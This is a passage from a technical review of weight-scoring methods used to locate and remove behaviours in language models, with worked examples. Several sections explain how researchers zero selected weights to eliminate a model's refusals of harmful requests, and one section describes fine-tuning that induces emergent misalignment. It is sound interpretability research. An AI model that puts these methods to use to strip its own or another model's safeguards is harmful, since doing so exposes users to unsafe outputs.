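Σ (p(y)/P) · ∂log p(y)/∂wᵢ = (1/P) · ∂P/∂wᵢ = ∂log P/∂wᵢ

where the sum now runs over the responses that show the behaviour. This is exactly what localisation needs. It describes how the weight affects the chance of the behaviour as a whole, however the model words it. Shapira and colleagues filter in this way, because their target set contains only cases in which the model gave in to the user. (The result is exact for responses drawn at random with the model's own probabilities, and only approximate if the model always picks its likeliest next word.)

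Filtering helps little when the model nearly always shows the behaviour. If the model refuses with a probability of 0.999, log P is already close to its maximum, and the slope in the example above falls to 0.001. This may explain why Orgad and colleagues' signed method didn't properly remove refusals when they applied it to refusal data, a failure they report without giving a reason. They succeeded by scoring harmful answers and removing the weights that made those answers less likely. In the example, the slope on a compliant answer is −0.999, about a thousand times larger in magnitude than the slope on a refusal. Wei and colleagues' unsigned method on refusals removes about 2,600 times as many weights as Orgad and colleagues needed to remove.

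For a signed score, the target responses should therefore come from a source other than the model, or from the model itself after strict filtering. Orgad and colleagues use altered copies of the model. One copy, with its refusals disabled, wrote their harmful answers. They also study emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as bad medical advice, makes a model misbehave on unrelated subjects. They fine-tune a copy on the bad advice, have it answer 1,000 new prompts, and use those answers to choose which weights to remove from the original model.

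An altered copy also has the advantage of writing much like the original. Answers written by people or by an unrelated model would differ in style as well as in behaviour, so a signed score would also pick out the weights that support the unfamiliar style. Wei and colleagues had Llama2-7B-chat write its own refusals. This suits their unsigned score, but it means they cannot distinguish weights that support refusing from weights that work against it.

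### Errors in the estimate

A weight that sits exactly where the loss is lowest has a gradient of zero, so its score is zero too. Removing it may still do a lot of damage, because the gradient only predicts the effect of small changes, and zeroing a weight isn't a small change. If the scores are used only to shortlist weights for a zeroing test, the test can rule out weights that have no effect, but it can't find important weights that scored too low to be shortlisted.

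First-order scores leave out the interactions between weights, which can add up when many weights are removed together. Suppose that removing any one of 1,000 weights raises the loss by 0.001. Adding up the scores predicts a total rise of 1. But 1,000 weights form 499,500 pairs, and if the interaction within each pair adds just 0.000002, the interactions contribute about another 1. If the interactions had random signs, they would mostly cancel and typically contribute only about 0.001. But the interactions between weights behind the same behaviour are unlikely to have random signs, because those weights take part in the same computation.

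First-order scores handle backup mechanisms especially badly. If either of two weights is enough to trigger a refusal, removing one changes almost nothing, so both can have gradients close to zero. Neither weight then makes the shortlist, even though removing both would stop the refusals.

One remedy is to remove the weights in batches and recompute the gradients after each batch, so that a backup weight gets a higher score once the weight it backs up is gone. The error is easy to measure by comparing the predicted total with the measured loss, as Le Cun and colleagues did for their small network.

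The chat template, the fixed set of markers that separates the user's message from the model's answer, causes a more practical problem. Models trained for conversation work best with these markers, but Orgad and colleagues found it substantially more effective to leave them out when computing both sets of scores. They suspect that the markers raise the scores of weights that process the template itself. This is plausible because the markers are the same in every example, so their contributions add up, while those of the varying content partly cancel. Subtracting the preservation list should remove some of these weights, as both datasets contain the same markers, but evidently it doesn't remove enough. Leaving the markers out assumes that the same weights produce the behaviour with and without the template.

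The scores also depend on which words of the response are used to compute them. Wei and colleagues prepared one version of their data with complete refusals and another with only the part that expresses the decision, such as "I am sorry". Much of the rest of a refusal is ordinary explanatory prose, so if the scores are computed on the complete refusal, weights that help to write such prose will also score highly.

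Any of these averages is noisy when it is taken over too few examples. For the preservation scores, Orgad and colleagues got better results with 412 examples than with 128, and no meaningful improvement beyond that. When they divided their harmful requests by subject, they left out subjects with fewer than 50 examples, because with such small sets they often removed weights that the model needed for other things.

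### Scores for changes other than removal

A first-order estimate multiplies a slope by a step. SNIP uses the weight as the step because zeroing a weight moves it by exactly that amount. Interventions that move the weight by a different amount need a different step.

When the goal is to undo fine-tuning, for instance, the step is the change that fine-tuning made. *Towards Comprehensive Post Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Safety Patching* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2024) multiplies each change by the gradient of the loss and takes the absolute value. It does this for two fine-tuned copies, one trained to resist harmful requests and one trained to refuse less, and then uses a set difference to reduce conflicts between the two sets of changes. Multiplying by the gradient improves on ranking weights by how far they moved, because a weight that moved far without affecting the loss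 gets a low score.

Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models*, replace both factors. Their Expected Safety Impact is

ESIᵢ = |σᵢ · ∂S/∂wᵢ|

where S is the average safety of the model's own answers to harmful prompts, and σᵢ is a standard deviation that stands for how far the weight is likely to move in fine-tuning. A second model acts as judge and gives the probability that an answer is safe. Picking one word at a time has no gradient, so Qi and colleagues replace each chosen word with a smooth mixture of words, which lets them trace the judge's score back to the weights of the model that wrote the answer.

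Using S avoids the cancellation that affects self-written text, because safe and unsafe answers receive different values. In the one-parameter example, if a judge gave refusals 1 and compliant answers 0, S would equal the probability of refusing, which has a slope of 0.09. S also measures safety directly, while the usual loss measures the probability of particular sentences.

The case for σᵢ is weaker if the aim is to remove weights. Qi and colleagues object that SNIP assumes each weight will change in proportion to its size. That is an assumption for fine-tuning or random noise, but zeroing a weight always changes it by its full size. A single number has no standard deviation, so σᵢ has to describe a group of weights, such as a whole matrix. Within each group, the score therefore ranks weights by gradient alone. The absolute value also discards the sign, so the score mixes weights that make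 the model safer with weights that make it less safe.

### Weight-Adjusted Gradients

Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs*, study the signed score in its own right:

WAGᵢ = −wᵢ · ∂L/∂wᵢ

This is the quantity called a above, and Shapira and colleagues use the same formula. Datta and colleagues contribute a mathematical interpretation and a set of tests on the most extreme scores.

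They prove that −WAGᵢ is the slope of the loss with respect to log|wᵢ|, so the score measures how sensitive the loss is to relative changes, such as making a weight 1% larger. If every weight changes from wᵢ to wᵢ(1 + εᵢ), the loss changes by approximately −Σ εᵢWAGᵢ, with an error that grows with the square of the changes. For relative changes of a fixed total size, the loss rises fastest when each εᵢ is proportional to −WAGᵢ. These results are correct, but they don't justify using the score for removal, because they concern small changes and removing a weight means setting εᵢ to −1. Lee and colleagues had already described their score as the effect of a small multiplicative change.

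Datta and colleagues ranked all the weights in the attention and MLP matrices of LLaMA3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-12B, using examples from programming, mathematics and common-sense tasks. They then zeroed up to two weights per million. In LLaMA3.2-3B, zeroing about 1,500 weights brought accuracy close to zero on most of the tasks. Zeroing the same number of weights chosen by magnitude alone or by gradient alone didn't consistently cause such a collapse.

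The failures were often drastic. One problem asked how much each child gets when Greg and three younger siblings share $20. With 8,000 weights zeroed, one version of Qwen3-4B repeated the name "Greg" over and over, and another wrote fluent sentences but divided the money by three. On a programming problem, the model with 4,000 weights zeroed never reached the body of the function. All the versions with weights chosen by magnitude alone or gradient alone solved both problems.

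This is good evidence that multiplying the two factors improves the very top of the ranking, but it isn't evidence that the selected weights serve only one task. Datta and colleagues used no preservation set and didn't check whether removing weights selected on mathematics harmed programming. Most of the selected weights were in the last layers whatever the task, and a model that repeats one word has lost more than the ability to do arithmetic. Many of these weights are probably ones that all text depends on, like the super weights.

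One result also casts doubt on the sign of the score. Removing the weights with the highest scores should raise the loss, and removing those with the most negative scores should lower it, but Datta and colleagues found that accuracy collapsed in both cases. They didn't measure the loss after removal, and their experiment doesn't show whether the prediction fails for single weights or only when thousands are removed at once. Either way, a large negative score doesn't mean that a weight is safe to remove, which supports the decision to protect weights by absolute value on the preservation set. The signs seem more reliable in the work of Orgad and colleagues, who protect such weights first. They found that removing weights from one end of the ranking made harmful answers rarer, while removing weights from the other end made them more common.

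Datta and colleagues also apply the score to four engineering problems. Two of them involve choosing layers:

- They sped up unlearning, which makes a model forget chosen material, by updating only the top-ranked 75% of layers. It ran 1.2 times as fast on LLaMA3.2-3B and 2.6 times as fast on Gemma3-12B, and the quality of forgetting improved on average.
- They chose which layer to edit when changing a stored fact, and got overall results 3.38% better than with a standard method based on causal analysis.

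The third application was dividing a fixed number of expert modules, which are small alternative sub-networks, among the layers of a model. The best version of the score beat the strongest existing allocation by about one percentage point on both models, but the best version was different for each model. The absolute score was the best version on Gemma3-12B but did slightly worse than the strongest existing allocation on LLaMA3.2-3B.

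The fourth application compares the score with a curvature-based one. Datta and colleagues stored most of a model's weights at low precision and used each score to decide which groups of weights to keep at higher precision. On programming tasks, LLaMA3.2-3B then averaged 35.2% with the absolute WAG score, 34.8% with the curvature score and 29.7% with magnitude. The first two differ by well under the margin of error. Adding the WAG and curvature scores gave 36.1%. The sum also scored highest on Gemma3-12B, with 53.6% against 53.3% for WAG and 52.4% for curvature. The gains are small, but they fit the Taylor expansion, in which the gradient and the curvature contribute separate terms.

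## Second-order scores: curvature and the optimal brain surgeon

The case for using curvature scores is strongest when the network is fully trained. At a minimum of the loss, every first-order score is zero, so only the curvature term of the Taylor expansion can distinguish the weights the network needs from the rest.

### Optimal brain damage

Le Cun and colleagues reach their score, which they named optimal brain damage, by making three assumptions:

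- Training has converged, so the gradient term is zero.
- Weights don't interact, so the off-diagonal entries of the Hessian drop out.
- The loss is close to quadratic, so the higher-order terms drop out too.

What remains for a single deleted weight is

sᵢ = ½ hᵢᵢwᵢ²

A weight of 0.5 with a curvature of 0.2 scores 0.025, and a weight of 0.1 with a curvature of 10 scores 0.05. Magnitude pruning would delete the smaller weight, even though that does twice as much damage as deleting the larger one.

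The diagonal costs about as much to compute as the gradient. For one example passing through a linear layer, the second derivative for a weight is

hᵢⱼ = sᵢ″ · xⱼ²

where sᵢ″ is the second derivative of the loss with respect to output i, and xⱼ is the input. (Here i and j give the weight's row and column.) Le Cun and colleagues pass the values of sᵢ″ backwards from layer to layer, much as ordinary training does with slopes. If every sᵢ″ were the same, the score would rank weights by wᵢⱼ²xⱼ², which is the Wanda score squared. Sun and colleagues accordingly describe Wanda as a revival of optimal brain damage, with the error in each neuron's output in place of the training loss.

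On a network that read handwritten digits, deleting weights in order of this score raised the loss much less than deleting them in order of magnitude. Random deletion raised it so much that its curve didn't fit on the same graph. With retraining, Le Cun and colleagues removed about 1,500 of the 2,578 parameters with almost no drop in performance.

They also used the scores to redesign an earlier network with 10,000 parameters, removing a layer that looked expendable. The training loss rose tenfold and the test loss rose by half, but the network misclassified fewer test digits. A score derived from the loss is useful only to the extent that the loss tracks the behaviour of interest.

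The first assumption is less safe in localisation, because the gradient on a target set is usually not zero. A curvature term helps near a minimum where the loss curves upward. For a behaviour that the model shows almost every time, however, the gradient and the curvature can both be close to zero. Suppose a single weight of 6.9 is the log-odds of refusing, so that the model refuses with probability 0.999. Zeroing the weight lowers the probability to 0.5 and raises the loss on a refusal by 0.69. The gradient term predicts a rise of 0.007, and the curvature term adds only 0.024.

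The score is also unsigned. At a minimum of the loss, no curvature is negative, so deleting any weight should raise the loss or leave it unchanged. Like unsigned SNIP, the score therefore suits a preservation set better than a target set.

### Optimal brain surgeon

Hassibi and Stork dropped the assumption that weights don't interact, and they let the remaining weights adjust to make up for the deleted one. Their method, optimal brain surgeon, looks for the set of changes δ that sets weight q to zero at the lowest cost:

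minimise ½ δᵀHδ, subject to δ_q = −w_q

Adding the constraint with a Lagrange multiplier λ and setting the derivative to zero gives Hδ + λe_q = 0, where e_q is a vector with 1 in position q and 0 elsewhere. So δ = −λH⁻¹e_q, and the constraint fixes λ at w_q/[H⁻¹]_qq. The best adjustment and its cost are then

δ = −(w_q / [H⁻¹]_qq) · H⁻¹e_q

L_q = w_q² / (2[H⁻¹]_qq)

Optimal brain damage uses h_qq as the curvature for weight q. Optimal brain surgeon replaces it with 1/[H⁻¹]_qq, the curvature along weight q once all the other weights have moved to compensate. This is never larger than h_qq, and the two are equal if the Hessian is diagonal.

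If two weights each have a curvature of 1 and their interaction is 0.9, optimal brain damage predicts that deleting one whose value is 1 will raise the loss by 0.5. The diagonal entry of the inverse Hessian is 1/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.26, so the optimal brain surgeon score is only 0.095. This score assumes that the other weight increases by 0.9, which offsets most of the increase in loss.

Hassibi and Stork's best-known test used XOR, the function that is true if exactly one of two inputs is true. They trained a network with nine weights until it made no errors, then compared deleting one weight by magnitude, by optimal brain damage and by optimal brain surgeon. Each method selected a different weight. After deletion by magnitude or optimal brain damage, retraining couldn't bring the error back to zero. Optimal brain surgeon also adjusted the remaining weights, and the error stayed at zero without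 retraining. From other random starting points, magnitude and optimal brain damage sometimes selected a correct weight, but only optimal brain surgeon did so every time.

On three classification benchmarks known as the MONK's problems, networks pruned with optimal brain surgeon were as accurate as networks trained with weight decay, which pushes weights towards zero during training. The pruned networks had 14 weights instead of 58 on the first problem, 15 instead of 39 on the second and 4 instead of 39 on the third. In NETtalk, a network that turns English text into speech sounds, the method cut the number of weights from 5,546 to 1,560 with some retraining, and the test error fell from 5,259 to 4,701.

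Hassibi and Stork found strongly non-diagonal Hessians in every problem they examined. This is a serious objection to optimal brain damage, which assumes a diagonal Hessian. But their networks had thousands of weights at most, and they tested only how much the deletions harmed performance.

### From the whole network to one layer

The inverse Hessian of a model with billions of weights is far beyond any computer's memory. Frantar and Alistarh (2023), in *SparseGPT*, got around this by changing the loss. They treat each linear layer separately and ask how far its outputs move on some sample text:

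‖WX − ŴX‖²

where X holds the layer's inputs, one column per token, and Ŵ is the pruned matrix.

This loss meets the conditions of the optimal brain surgeon exactly. It is quadratic, so it has no higher-order terms, and it reaches its minimum of zero at the original weights, so the gradient there is zero. Each row of W produces its own output, so the rows don't interact. Every row has the same Hessian, XXᵀ (apart from a factor of 2 that doesn't affect the ranking), and its size depends on the number of inputs rather than the number of weights.

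Once different rows have lost different weights, each row needs its own inverse Hessian. SparseGPT avoids this by processing the columns from left to right and adjusting only the weights to the right of each deletion to compensate for it, so all rows can share one sequence of inverses. It chooses which weights to delete in blocks of 128 columns, so that each block's choices take into account any changes made to its weights while processing earlier blocks.

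Frantar and Alistarh pruned models with 175 billion parameters in about four hours on one GPU. Removing half the weights with their method lowered OPT-175B's perplexity from 8.35 to 8.21, while removing half by magnitude raised it to about 43,000.

SparseGPT's score for a weight is

Sᵢⱼ = Wᵢⱼ² / [(XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹]ⱼⱼ

where the small constant λ keeps the matrix invertible. Sun and colleagues show what happens if one sets λ to zero and keeps only the diagonal of XXᵀ. The diagonal entry for input j is ‖Xⱼ‖², its inverse is 1/‖Xⱼ‖², and the score becomes

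Sᵢⱼ = Wᵢⱼ²‖Xⱼ‖² = (|Wᵢⱼ| · ‖Xⱼ‖)²

This is the square of the Wanda score. Squaring doesn't change the order of positive numbers, so the two select the same weights.

The full version, which includes the off-diagonal entries, shares Wanda's main weakness for localisation. The denominator depends on the input j but not on the output i, so the data again supply only one number per column. Correlations between inputs change that number, since an input that the others can predict scores lower. But the score uses no information about the response. Frantar and Alistarh stress that their method uses no gradient from the model as a whole.

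A small target set also makes the score depend heavily on the choice of λ. The down-projection in each MLP of Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 inputs, but 128 refusals of 50 tokens each give only 6,400 columns of X, so XXᵀ has no inverse.

### Fisher information and Kronecker factors

Keeping the model's own loss requires an approximation to its Hessian that takes less compute, usually the Fisher information. If responses are sampled from the model's own probabilities, the average squared gradient of log p equals the average second derivative of the loss. Suppose again that a model refuses with probability 0.9, and that its one parameter sets the log-odds of refusal. The gradient is 0.1 for a refusal and −0.9 for a compliant answer, so the average square is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09. The second derivative of the loss is 0.9 × 0.1, which is also 0.09.

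The equality fails if the responses are not sampled from the model. On refusals alone the average squared gradient is 0.01, and on compliant answers alone it is 0.81, while the curvature is 0.09 in both cases. If the model refuses with probability 0.999, the average squared gradient on compliant answers is about a thousand times the curvature. Statisticians call the average over fixed responses the empirical Fisher. On a target set of answers that the model would rarely give, it measures gradient size, like the unsigned SNIP score. It may still be useful there, but the argument from curvature no longer supports it.

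The diagonal of the Fisher gives every weight its own number from the data, at the cost of ignoring interactions. Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, or K-FAC, keeps many of the interactions within a layer by splitting the Fisher into two small matrices:

F ≈ G ⊗ A

A is the average of xxᵀ over the layer's inputs x, and G is the average of eeᵀ, where e is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs. The symbol ⊗ means that the entry for a pair of weights is the product of one entry from G and one from A.

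Up to scale, A is SparseGPT's Hessian, so SparseGPT is K-FAC with G replaced by the identity matrix. It therefore ignores how the outputs affect the response. In the earlier example, two weights of 0.5 share an input of 2, and the slope of the loss on a refusal is −0.3 at one output and 0.01 at the other. With so little data, only the diagonal versions are worth computing, and the layer-output version gives both weights the same score. Including the squared slopes makes the scores 0.045 and 0.00005, a ratio of 900 to 1.

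The scores therefore differ in how much they can reveal about a behaviour, even though all of them are second-order:

| Curvature used | Loss it describes | Numbers from the data that reach the scores of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Diagonal layer Hessian (Wanda squared) | Error in the layer's output | 4,096, one per input |
| Full layer Hessian (SparseGPT) | Error in the layer's output | 4,096, one per input |
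| K-FAC | Loss on the response | 8,192, one per input and one per output |
| Fisher diagonal | Loss on the response | About 16.8 million, one per weight |

A poor result for SparseGPT's score on refusals would therefore be weak evidence against the Fisher diagonal. K-FAC falls between the two, since it can favour particular outputs but can pick out a connection only through its row and column.

### Zeroing without compensation

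In localisation, researchers zero the selected weights and leave the rest unchanged. The surgeon score predicts the damage after the remaining weights have been adjusted to minimise it, so it doesn't measure the effect of zeroing alone.

If we add a third weight to the earlier pair, also with a value of 1 but with a curvature of 0.3 and no interactions, both formulas give it a score of 0.15. Optimal brain surgeon therefore ranks it above the first weight of the pair, which scores 0.095. But if the other weights stay fixed, zeroing that first weight raises the loss by 0.5, more than three times as much as zeroing the third. For deleting one weight without adjusting the others, the simpler score of optimal brain damage is the correct second-order estimate, and using the inverse Hessian makes the ranking worse.

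Interactions between weights still matter when many are set to zero together, but the second-order estimate takes them from the Hessian itself rather than its inverse. Multiplying the Hessian by a vector takes only a few passes through the network, so researchers could compute the estimate for a whole candidate set, including interactions, without storing the matrix.

Sun and colleagues' compression experiments fit this account. They used SparseGPT's score to remove half of LLaMA-7B's weights without adjusting the rest. With SparseGPT's usual grouping of columns, the perplexity was 8.02, compared with 7.22 for the full method, which adjusts the remaining weights. Ranking weights within each row lowered the perplexity without adjustment to 7.41, slightly worse than Wanda's 7.26. So without the adjustment, the correlations in the inverse Hessian gave no advantage over Wanda when both methods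 ranked weights within rows. The adjustment helps most when the selection is poor or the pruning severe. It didn't help Wanda at 50% sparsity, but at 70% it lowered the perplexity from 84.50 to 29.65.

One could instead defend the surgeon score as a measure of how poorly the rest of the network can compensate for a weight's removal. Removing high-scoring weights might then make a behaviour harder to restore by further training, though this is a guess that would need an experiment. It matters because Orgad and colleagues saw most of a removed behaviour return after training on 30 examples.

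It is hard to find tests of a full surgeon score that is built on the model's own loss and aimed at one behaviour of a large language model. The closest work is *Hierarchical Safety Realignment* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2025), which computes SparseGPT's layer-level score on safety data for vision-language models.

### Forgetting a class of images

The Fisher diagonal has a better record of isolating something specific, though mostly in image classifiers. Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2023), in *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening*, wanted to make a trained classifier forget chosen images. They compute the Fisher diagonal on those images and on all the training data, and select a weight if

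Fᵢ(target) > α · Fᵢ(all data)

They then multiply each selected weight by λFᵢ(all data)/Fᵢ(target), or by 1 if that is smaller. In most tests on their smaller network, α was 10 and λ was 1, so every selected weight shrank to less than a tenth of its size. The procedure is therefore close to zeroing the selected weights, and it does not adjust the others.

The rule amounts to comparing two curvature scores, although it contains no weight magnitudes. Dividing ½wᵢ²Fᵢ(target) by ½wᵢ²Fᵢ(all data) cancels wᵢ², as the weight cancels in the ratio of two Wanda scores. Here the remaining ratio is specific to each weight, whereas Wanda's is the same for a whole column.

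The main test used CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. The method changed 1.7% of a network's 11 million parameters to make it forget rockets. Accuracy on rockets fell from 80.9% to 0, while accuracy on the other classes fell from 76.3% to 74.5%. A network retrained from scratch without rockets scored 72.8% on those other classes. In a larger network, a vision transformer, accuracy on rockets again fell to 0, while accuracy on the other classes stayed at 88.9%.

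Results were less clear-cut when the target had more in common with the remaining data. On a version of the dataset that groups rockets with other vehicles, the small network's accuracy on rockets fell to 2.2%. The retrained network still labelled 10.7% of them correctly because rockets resemble other vehicles, so the method had also removed some shared knowledge. For 100 images drawn at random, accuracy fell only from 95.3% to 93.6%, close to the 94.1% of a network trained without them, so there was little specific to those images to remove.

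Curvature may explain only part of the method's success. Fisher Forgetting, an older method, uses the same kind of information to add noise throughout the network, and in the rocket test it left accuracy on the other 99 classes at 1.2%, about chance. Foster and colleagues added a strict comparison with the rest of the data, but they didn't try that comparison with magnitude, Wanda or SNIP scores. A follow-up, *Loss-Free Machine Unlearning* (Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup, 2024), replaces the Fisher diagonal with the gradient of the size of the network's output. This version needs no labels and remained competitive with existing methods, so the Fisher diagonal can't be essential.

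Researchers have since applied the method to language models. *FALCON* (2025) adapts it as a baseline, using log-perplexity on both datasets and searching over thresholds from 0.1 to 5. A threshold below 1 can select weights that matter more to the data to be kept than to the target, which defeats the purpose unless the damping is mild. *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) keeps the tenfold threshold and applies the rule to single records. With only one record, the target side of the ratio is that record's squared gradient, so the method uses only first-order information despite being called second-order.

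### Memorised text in flat directions

The most detailed use of curvature in a language model concerns text that the model has memorised word for word. Earlier studies found that the loss on a memorised example is sharply curved, because a small change to the weights stops the model from reciting the text correctly. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) argue that this pattern reverses when the curvature is averaged over many examples.

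Suppose each of 1,000 memorised passages relies on its own direction in weight space, with a curvature of 100 on that passage and none on the others. Averaged over all 1,000 passages, each of these directions has a curvature of 0.1. A direction that every passage uses, with a curvature of only 1 on each, averages 1. The directions with the highest curvature on a single passage therefore have the lowest average curvature.

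Merullo and colleagues computed K-FAC for the MLP matrices of OLMo-2 7B from about 20 million tokens. The eigenvectors of G and A define new axes for each matrix, and the products of their eigenvalues give the average curvature along each axis. At the input to the MLP in layer 22, memorised text activated the flattest half of the directions 23% more strongly than other text did. Other text activated the 10% with the highest curvature 26% more strongly than memorised text did.

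They then edited two of the three MLP matrices in layers 23 to 25, keeping the directions with the highest curvature until these made up 60% of the total curvature and deleting the rest. For comparison, they ran BalancedSubnet, which uses memorised examples to learn which individual weights to switch off. They also tried deleting the weakest components of a matrix's singular value decomposition (SVD), which needs no data and is the closest equivalent of magnitude pruning for directions.

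| Version of OLMo-2 7B | Training passages recited exactly | Historical quotations recited exactly | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.04 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.59 |
| K-FAC | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.84 |
| SVD | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.49 |

The quotations are a harder test because BalancedSubnet hadn't trained on them, and both edits that delete directions did far better than it did on them. But SVD did about as well as K-FAC without measuring curvature, which weakens the case that curvature was responsible. K-FAC had a clearer lead in the 1-billion-parameter model, where 27.7% of quotations remained memorised after K-FAC and 39.6% after SVD, and in an image classifier that had memorised wrong labels. All the edits relied on some supervision, because Merullo and colleagues used memorised examples to choose which layers to edit.

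The K-FAC edit removed more than memorised text. The model kept 95–106% of its original scores on logical reasoning and 93–99% on questions that came with a source, but only 74–86% on questions that required recalling facts and 66–74% on mathematics. In one word problem, the edited model wrote the same steps as the original but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Recall fell most for kinds of facts that are rare in the training data, and accuracy on naming a company's chief executive fell by 78%.

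This fits the idea that averaging leaves rarely used mechanisms in flat directions, whatever their purpose. It also suggests looking for a particular behaviour in directions that are flat on general text and curved on the target set. Foster and colleagues make a similar comparison for single weights. Merullo and colleagues computed curvature only on general training text, so their edit removes arithmetic, rare facts and recitation together. They also caution that some flat directions may hold precise and sophisticated mechanisms rather than memorised answers, and that memorised text may resurface after further training.

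Scoring directions instead of individual weights avoids the compensation problem. K-FAC's approximate Hessian is diagonal in its own eigenbasis, so deleting one direction requires no adjustment to the others, and optimal brain damage and optimal brain surgeon give the same scores. But each direction generally involves every entry of a matrix, so deleting one changes millions of weights slightly and can't be turned into a short list of weights to set to zero.

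## A worked example: four weights scored on two tasks

A layer with two inputs and two outputs is small enough to score by hand, and the four families of score already disagree on it. The outputs are

y₁ = 2x₁ + 0.5x₂

y₂ = 0.4x₁ + x₂

so W₁₁ = 2, W₁₂ = 0.5, W₂₁ = 0.4 and W₂₂ = 1.

The slopes of the loss at the two outputs represent the rest of the network. On general text, the slope is 1 at output 1 and 0 at output 2, so general text uses only output 1. The slopes are reversed for the target behaviour, which uses only output 2. Both inputs are ±1 on general text. On the target, x₁ is still ±1, but x₂ is ±1.5. Each dataset consists of four equally common examples, one for each combination of signs.

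Because these losses are linear, the effect of zeroing a weight can be calculated exactly. Zeroing W₂₂ changes the loss by 1.5 on every target example and has no effect on general text. Zeroing W₂₁ changes the target loss by 0.4. The other two weights affect only general text, where zeroing W₁₁ changes the loss by 2. A search for the target's weights should therefore rank W₂₂ first.

### The scores

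The table gives Wanda scores per example, using the root mean square of each input as its norm, and omits constant factors from the second-order scores. Neither choice affects the rankings.

| Score | Data | W₁₁ | W₁₂ | W₂₁ | W₂₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | Either | 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Wanda | General | 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Wanda | Target | 2 | 0.75 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| Layer-wise second-order | General | 4 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 1 |
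| Layer-wise second-order | Target | 4 | 0.56 | 0.16 | 2.25 |
| Unsigned SNIP | General | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Unsigned SNIP | Target | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| Fisher | General | 4 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Fisher | Target | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 2.25 |
| Signed SNIP | Either | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

W₁₁ has the highest Wanda score on the target task, even though that task never uses it. Zeroing W₁₁ would damage general text and leave the behaviour intact.

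Subtracting the general list doesn't help, because W₁₁ also has the highest score on general text, so the set difference of the two top weights is empty. Longer lists of equal length give the same result, because Wanda ranks the four weights in the same order on both datasets. Ranking within each row also fails, because W₁₁ leads row 1 and W₂₂ leads row 2 on both datasets. *How Fragile Is On-Device Language Model Safety?* (2026) looks for safety weights this way, by computing Wanda scores on response tokens and taking a set difference.

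Lists of different lengths can give the right answer by luck. With Wanda scores, taking the top two weights on the target and removing the top one on general text leaves W₂₂. Magnitude scores also leave W₂₂, without using any data. If the two datasets swap roles, Wanda again leaves W₂₂ as the weight specific to general text, even though general text doesn't use it. Wei and colleagues tried cut-offs from 0.1% to 90% for their SNIP lists and measured the results. A search like that would find W₂₂ in this layer even with magnitude scores, but only because it measures the results.

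With unsigned SNIP, the top weight is W₂₂ on the target and W₁₁ on general text, so the set difference over the whole matrix correctly gives W₂₂. Ranking within each row can give the wrong answer, because both weights in row 2 score zero on general text and one of them must still rank first. Lee and colleagues allow ties to be broken arbitrarily, and if this tie goes to W₂₂, the subtraction removes the weight it should keep. A similar tie in row 1 can put W₁₂ on the final list, although the target doesn't use it. Exact ties are rare in a real model, but in rows that barely affect the loss, the order of the tiny scores may be mostly noise.

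The layer-wise second-order scores, which are the squares of Wanda's, rank the same wrong weight first. Their formula is exact for the error in a layer's output, as Frantar, Singh and Alistarh (2022) note in *Optimal Brain Compression*, but that error is the wrong quantity to measure here.

The Fisher scores are likewise the squares of the unsigned SNIP scores, and they identify W₂₂. This result does not depend on curvature, because the loss is linear. Its true Hessian is zero, so optimal brain damage with exact second derivatives would give all four weights a score of zero.

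### Why the signed average is zero

On the target, the gradient for W₂₂ is the slope at output 2, which is 1, multiplied by the input x₂. This gradient is +1.5 on half the examples and −1.5 on the other half, so it averages zero. The other gradients either cancel in the same way or are zero on every example. Lee and colleagues' original SNIP score is also zero for every weight, because they take the absolute value after averaging.

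Zeroing W₂₂ raises the loss by 1.5 on half the examples and lowers it by 1.5 on the other half, so the average loss doesn't change and the estimate of zero is correct.

Researchers who prune larger units than single weights had the same problem. *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (2019), which scores whole attention heads, reports that taking the absolute value for each example before averaging was crucial, because strongly positive and strongly negative examples otherwise cancelled out. Wei and colleagues took their order of averaging from that work. Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016), in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, explain why the absolute value still carries information in a trained network. The signed term averages zero but varies from example to example, and its average absolute value grows with its standard deviation. For W₂₂,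 the average absolute value and the standard deviation are both 1.5. If x₂ followed a bell curve with the same spread, the average absolute value would be about 1.2.

In a random sample of 100 target examples, noise would typically move the signed score of W₂₂ by about 0.15 in either direction, so W₂₂ might come first or last in a signed ranking by chance.

Signed scores work if the slope changes sign along with the input. Suppose the target response requires y₂ to have the same sign as x₂, so that the slope at output 2 is −1 when x₂ is positive and +1 when it is negative. The gradient for W₂₂ is then −1.5 on every example, and the signed score correctly predicts that removing the weight raises the loss by 1.5. The signed score of W₂₁ is still zero, because the sign of x₁ is unrelated to the slope. The unsigned score of W₂₁ remains 0.4, so the signed score now separates the two weights more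 sharply than the unsigned score does. The Wanda scores don't change.

### Changing one fact at a time

Wanda can succeed if the inputs differ enough between the datasets. Suppose x₂ is ±0.1 on general text instead of ±1. The general Wanda scores become 2, 0.05, 0.4 and 0.1. W₂₁ now scores highest in row 2 on general text, while W₂₂ still scores highest in that row on the target, so the set difference by row is W₂₂. This happens whenever the size of x₂ on general text is below 0.4, the value at which the two weights in row 2 tie.

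The method still detects only a highly active input. If W₁₂ were 1.6 instead of 0.5, it would score 2.4 on the target task, above W₁₁'s 2, but only 0.16 on general text. The set difference by row would then contain both W₁₂ and W₂₂, and the pair would pass the usual two-sided test even though W₁₂ contributes nothing to the behaviour.

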